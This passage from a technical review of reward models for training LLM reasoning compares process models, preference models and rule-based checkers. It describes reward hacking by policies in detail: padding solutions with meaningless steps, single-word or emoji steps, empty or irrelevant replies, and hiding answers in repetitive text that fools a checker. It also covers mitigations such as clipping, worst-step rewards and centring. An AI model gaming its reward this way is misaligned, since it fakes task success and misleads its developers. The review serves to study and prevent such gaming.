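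The estimate assumes that rewording does not itself change a solution's score. When the team reworded ordinary solutions, the 7B Skywork model's scores fell by only 0.02 on average, which supports the assumption. Rewording the untrained policy's AIME solutions and scoring them with the 1.5B model would have been a more direct control.

### Limits of the experiment

The policy was weak and the problems were very hard, so even an excellent reward model would have had few correct solutions to reward. If a policy solves a problem 3% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer 78% of the time, and GRPO then has only wrong answers to compare.

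Tiwari and colleagues also didn't train a policy on a preference reward model, so their experiment can't show whether one would have been less prone to over-optimisation. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, general Skywork models improved a small Llama policy's mathematics, but that policy could already solve a quarter of the problems, so the difference between the two results may be due more to difficulty than to the kind of reward model. Matching model families seemed to help in the RewardBench 2 experiments, but the Qwen policy still over-optimised Qwen's own process model.

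The paper concludes that process models detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. Its tests on fixed solutions only partly support this. In these tests, the team altered solutions and questions from ProcessBench and measured the average change in score.

| Alteration | Qwen 7B | Skywork-o1 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
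| Unsupported assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The scores fell sharply when the numbers stopped matching, so they measure more than fluency. Removing the question had little effect, which fits the earlier finding that these models' scores depend mostly on whether a solution is consistent.

The effect of swapping in an unrelated question is unclear because the paper's results conflict. In its plots and text, Skywork's model lowers the scores of most mismatched solutions by about 0.8, while Qwen's scores barely change. But its summary table shows a larger average drop for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20). The team also ran an automated search for added text that raises the scores of flawed solutions, and its success varied greatly between reward models.

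### Preference models and hacked answers

Researchers have mostly tested general preference models for similar weaknesses by giving them prepared pairs of answers. For *HARVE* (2026), Liu, Bo and colleagues built a set of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and a "hacked" one. In the pairs written for the set, the hacked answer keeps the length, structure and tone of the sound one but has a single serious flaw, such as an invented authority, a missing part of the argument or a deleted caveat.

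Eight discriminative preference models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored the sound answer above the hacked one in 67.5% to 84.1% of the 967 held-out test pairs, depending on the model. The results varied much more by type of flaw. When the hacked answer had lost its caveats, one 3B model preferred the sound answer only 21% of the time. Larger models weren't consistently better, and the 20B model came third.

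Most of the purpose-built pairs concern law, policy and compliance, so they are weak evidence about mathematics. The hard part of RM-Bench is more useful for that because it pairs a right answer with a better-presented wrong one. On its mathematics questions, the same eight models picked the right answer between 31% and 70% of the time, and four did worse than guessing. The 2024 Skywork-Reward 8B had the best result on the hacked pairs (84.1%) but got only 36.8% of the hard mathematics pairs right. The stronger 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 was not among the eight.

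Liu, Bo and colleagues also tried to repair the models without retraining them. A discriminative model computes its score by multiplying a vector of weights, w, with its internal representation of the answer. The team took pairs that a model had ranked wrongly, found the average direction from the sound answer's representation to the hacked one's, and repeated this for each type of flaw. They then reduced the weight on those directions:

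w(new) = w − α × Pw

Here Pw is the part of w that lies along the flawed directions, and α sets how much of it to subtract. The edit improved accuracy on the targeted flaws by an average of 21.1 points and on hard RM-Bench pairs by 2.4 points. On hard mathematics, one 7B model rose from 30.9% to 52.9%, but a 3B model fell from 36.2% to 28.9%, so a developer would have to test the edited model on mathematics before using it.

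Harmless changes in wording or format can also reverse a preference model's ranking. For reWordBench, Wu and colleagues altered RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better, including typos, added quotation marks and translation into Spanish and back. Some leading reward models fell below 50% accuracy on some of these changes. The accuracy of a reward model the team trained in the standard way dropped from 93.6% to 78.3% on chat, from 70.6% to 54.1% on difficult chat, and by even more on reasoning. The team also trained a version to give paraphrases similar scores. Language models aligned with this version produced the better output in up to 59% of comparisons with those aligned using the standard one.

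These losses and the tiny score changes in Tiwari and colleagues' rewording test measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that process models are more robust. A change of 0.02 in a score can reverse a close ranking, and many of the reWordBench alterations are much harsher than a paraphrase. More importantly, an answer that a reward model misjudges in a prepared pair harms training only if the policy produces something similar.

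### Capping the reward from extra steps

When a checker is available, a developer can add step scores to the checker's reward instead of using them alone. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, with a 1.5B Qwen2 policy on MATH. The policy's reward was the sum of its step scores, each at most 1, plus 5 if the final answer was right. They also applied the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

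Because the step scores are summed, a policy can raise its reward by adding unnecessary steps. Six such steps scored 0.9 each add 5.4, which is more than the reward for a correct answer. The policy learned to exploit this. In one sample it wrote a string of steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", followed by fragments that did nothing to solve the problem, and earned a total of 146. As training continued, some steps shrank to a single word or an emoji.

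The paper offers two ways to close the loophole. One is to clip the scores at a threshold η:

reward(k) = min(s(k) − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, a step scored 0.98 earns nothing and a step scored 0.3 costs 0.6. Extra steps can then never add to the total. The other is to pay each step the difference between its own score and the next one's:

reward(k) = s(k) − s(k+1)

The last step gets no reward because the checker already covers the final answer, and the step before it gets its full score. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. Reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward plus all later rewards, so the credits are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0. Each step before the last is therefore credited with its own score, however many steps follow.

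| Reward | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9 |
| Checker only | 30.6 |
| Checker and outcome reward model | 30.6 |
| Checker and raw step scores, after one epoch | 11.2 |
| Checker and clipped scores | 30.3 |
| Checker and score differences | 30.7 |
| Checker, clipping and differences | 31.4 |

Both methods prevented the collapse, but the best combination beat the checker alone by less than a point. The outcome reward model added nothing, probably because it only estimates what the checker already determines. A developer with reliable reference answers therefore has little reason to use an outcome reward model during training.

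### Scoring by the worst step

Clipping and differencing keep the usual practice of adding up rewards. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that the adding up is itself the main cause of the trouble. In best-of-N, developers often judge a solution by its worst step, so they propose training the policy to raise the worst step's score too. Their method, called PURE, does this by rescaling the step scores before the usual sum:

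reward(k) = s(k) × e^(−s(k)/T) / Σ e^(−s(j)/T)

The sum runs over all the steps, and a small T puts almost all the weight on the lowest score. With T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 become rewards of about 0.001, 0.198 and 0.005. These rewards add up to 0.204, close to the lowest score of 0.2, while the original scores add up to 1.8. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets credit of about 0.2, and the step after it gets almost none.

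The difference matters because some kinds of text score well even when the solution they lead to is wrong. Cheng and colleagues give an example of a wrong solution with three steps of preliminary thinking followed by six steps of calculation. Summing the rewards made the thinking more likely and the flawed calculation less likely, so the policy was learning to write preliminary thinking without solving the problem. The worst-step rule made every step less likely, most of all the first wrong one.

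A process model trained on PRM800K was used to train several Qwen2.5 policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. When the rewards for each reasoning step were summed, training collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training. Using the lowest step reward instead of the sum raised the average to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training with a checker that compares final answers with reference answers. It also reached the checker's accuracy on MATH500 in about a third of the training steps. A process model can therefore improve a policy without reference answers, at least for a while, when the policy can already solve many of the problems.

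The improvement reversed at about step 270, when the reward rose sharply while accuracy fell, and the policy began to write empty replies or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday." This happened in every run that used only the process model. The published averages come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't include the collapse. A developer with no reference answers would have trouble knowing when to stop training.

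Cheng and colleagues attribute the empty replies to the discriminative process model scoring each step from only the text up to that point. Its score therefore can't reflect that nothing follows. The same explanation fits the one-sentence replies in the run by Tiwari and colleagues. A generative reward model that processes the whole reply before scoring it might avoid this error, but Cheng and colleagues leave that to future work.

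### Adding outcome checks

The collapse was much easier to prevent when some of the problems had reference answers. Cheng and colleagues supplied answers for about 800 problems, a tenth of the total, and added a checker's reward on those. Training then remained about as stable as with a checker on every problem.

| Reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of five tests | AMC 2023 | Average of the other four |
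|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| Checker on all problems | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Process model only | 49.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 |
| Process model, checker on a tenth | 53.3 | 82.5 | 46.0 |

The mixed reward's five-point lead comes almost entirely from one competition set of 40 problems, and across the other four tests the lead is less than a point. A stronger reason to mix the two rewards is that doing so gave similar accuracy with far fewer reference answers and without the collapse.

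Even with a checker, training can collapse if the step rewards are too large. In a separate run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues doubled these rewards, and training collapsed at step 365. The policy had begun to bury right answers in long, repetitive text, and the checker still accepted them. This behaviour became dominant within five updates. Giving such answers zero reward hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition test didn't catch.

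Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use reference answers to decide how each process score should count. They sample several attempts at a problem and compute

advantage = outcome advantage + λ × (S − m)

S is the attempt's process score, and λ sets how much weight it gets. For a wrong attempt, m is the average process score of all the wrong attempts at that problem, and for a right one it is zero. In one of the paper's examples, a fluent solution assumes that four variables are equal and gets 3/4 as the maximum of an expression whose true maximum is about 0.81. Its process score was 0.736 and the average for the wrong attempts was 0.643, so it got a bonus of 0.093 (before multiplying by λ) instead of 0.736.

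The reward model was a recalibrated version of the same Qwen process model that had rewarded empty replies. With eight attempts per problem, a 1.5B policy scored 74.9% on MATH500, compared with 68.4% for a checker alone and 69.7% for a checker with 16 attempts. Without the centring (m = 0 throughout), the policy scored only 67.8%, so the step scores did slight harm until the team adjusted them. A 7B policy also improved on MATH500 and two other sets, but a checker-only baseline did better on the remaining three, scoring 66.0% against 57.0% on AMC 2023.

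When Rezaei Ravari and colleagues apply centring, they subtract a number only from wrong attempts. This reduces noise, but it also removes a steady push towards wrong answers in general, which is probably the main reason the method works. They argue that centring only reduces noise and leaves the average update unchanged, which would be true if they subtracted the same number from every attempt.

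Centring wouldn't have fixed the AIME experiment, though. When every attempt at a problem is wrong, the outcome advantage is zero and only the process scores count. If an empty reply scored 1.0 and the other seven attempts scored 0.5, the empty reply would still get a bonus of 0.44, while each of the others would get −0.06. The method needs problems that the policy solves reasonably often, and the team trained on MATH problems, which are much easier than AIME's.

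### Step rewards without a learned model

Step rewards can also come from rules. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5B Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, whose reference solutions show each calculation. Their process reward is the share of the model's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty if the model writes more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

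| Weight on steps / final answer | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.1 |
| 0 / 1 | 53.8 |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 49.3 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 57.4 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 61.1 |
| 1 / 0 | 63.7 |

Step rewards improved results by about 10 points, which suggests that much of the problem elsewhere comes from errors in learned step scores. However, the comparison favours step rewards for two reasons. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually gives the final answer, so the step rewards include much of the outcome reward. The untrained baseline also had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

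Better answers didn't come with better reasoning. On 45 questions, 22% of the solutions from the policy trained on steps alone were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the policy trained on final answers. The paper's measurements contradict its abstract, which reports better traces for the step-trained policy. Putting a tenth of the weight on the final answer raised the share of well-formed solutions to 60% and lowered accuracy by less than three points.

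Other attempts at step rewards have failed entirely. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of its step rewards worked for any of three model sizes on two datasets, whether they came from a language-model judge, from rules that compared intermediate values or from the policy's own uncertainty. Where a plausible signal existed, it didn't transfer between linear algebra and logic. In their survey, Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that process models rank finished solutions better than outcome models do but have no advantage in reinforcement learning. They suggest that limited training data makes the process models' scores too noisy.

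### How DeepSeek and NVIDIA divided the work

Two developers that trained reasoning models at larger scale used no learned reward for mathematics. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) rewarded correct final answers, passed tests and the required format. They rejected both outcome and process reward models for reasoning because they had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated training.

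This concern is more pressing when training is longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with rule-based rewards alone, ran for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. PURE also used 512 responses per step, and its process model worked for about 270 steps before over-optimisation set in.

DeepSeek used preference models for general requests. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs, none of them about reasoning problems. That model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. A separate safety model evaluated both the reasoning and the summary. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

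In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA trained 8B and 14B models in stages, choosing the source of the reward by subject. The first stage, of about 800 steps, used a 72B preference reward model trained on 82,000 pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Later stages scored mathematics answers with a rule-based checker and programming answers by running the code.

The team removed mathematics and competitive programming from the preference stage because the reward model was less reliable there than a checker. In an early experiment, leaving the mathematics in lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME by 2%. They also took the remaining prompts from the reward model's own training data, since unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. Larger reward models were better at scoring unfamiliar answers, while smaller models' scores depended more on style.

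The preference stage still improved the models' results in mathematics and code. Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute this to shorter and less repetitive reasoning, which leaves more of the length limit for solving the problem. Their reward model normally received only the final summary, but if the policy failed to finish its reasoning, it received the whole unfinished text. That text usually scored low because it was unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and the low scores happened to discourage rambling.
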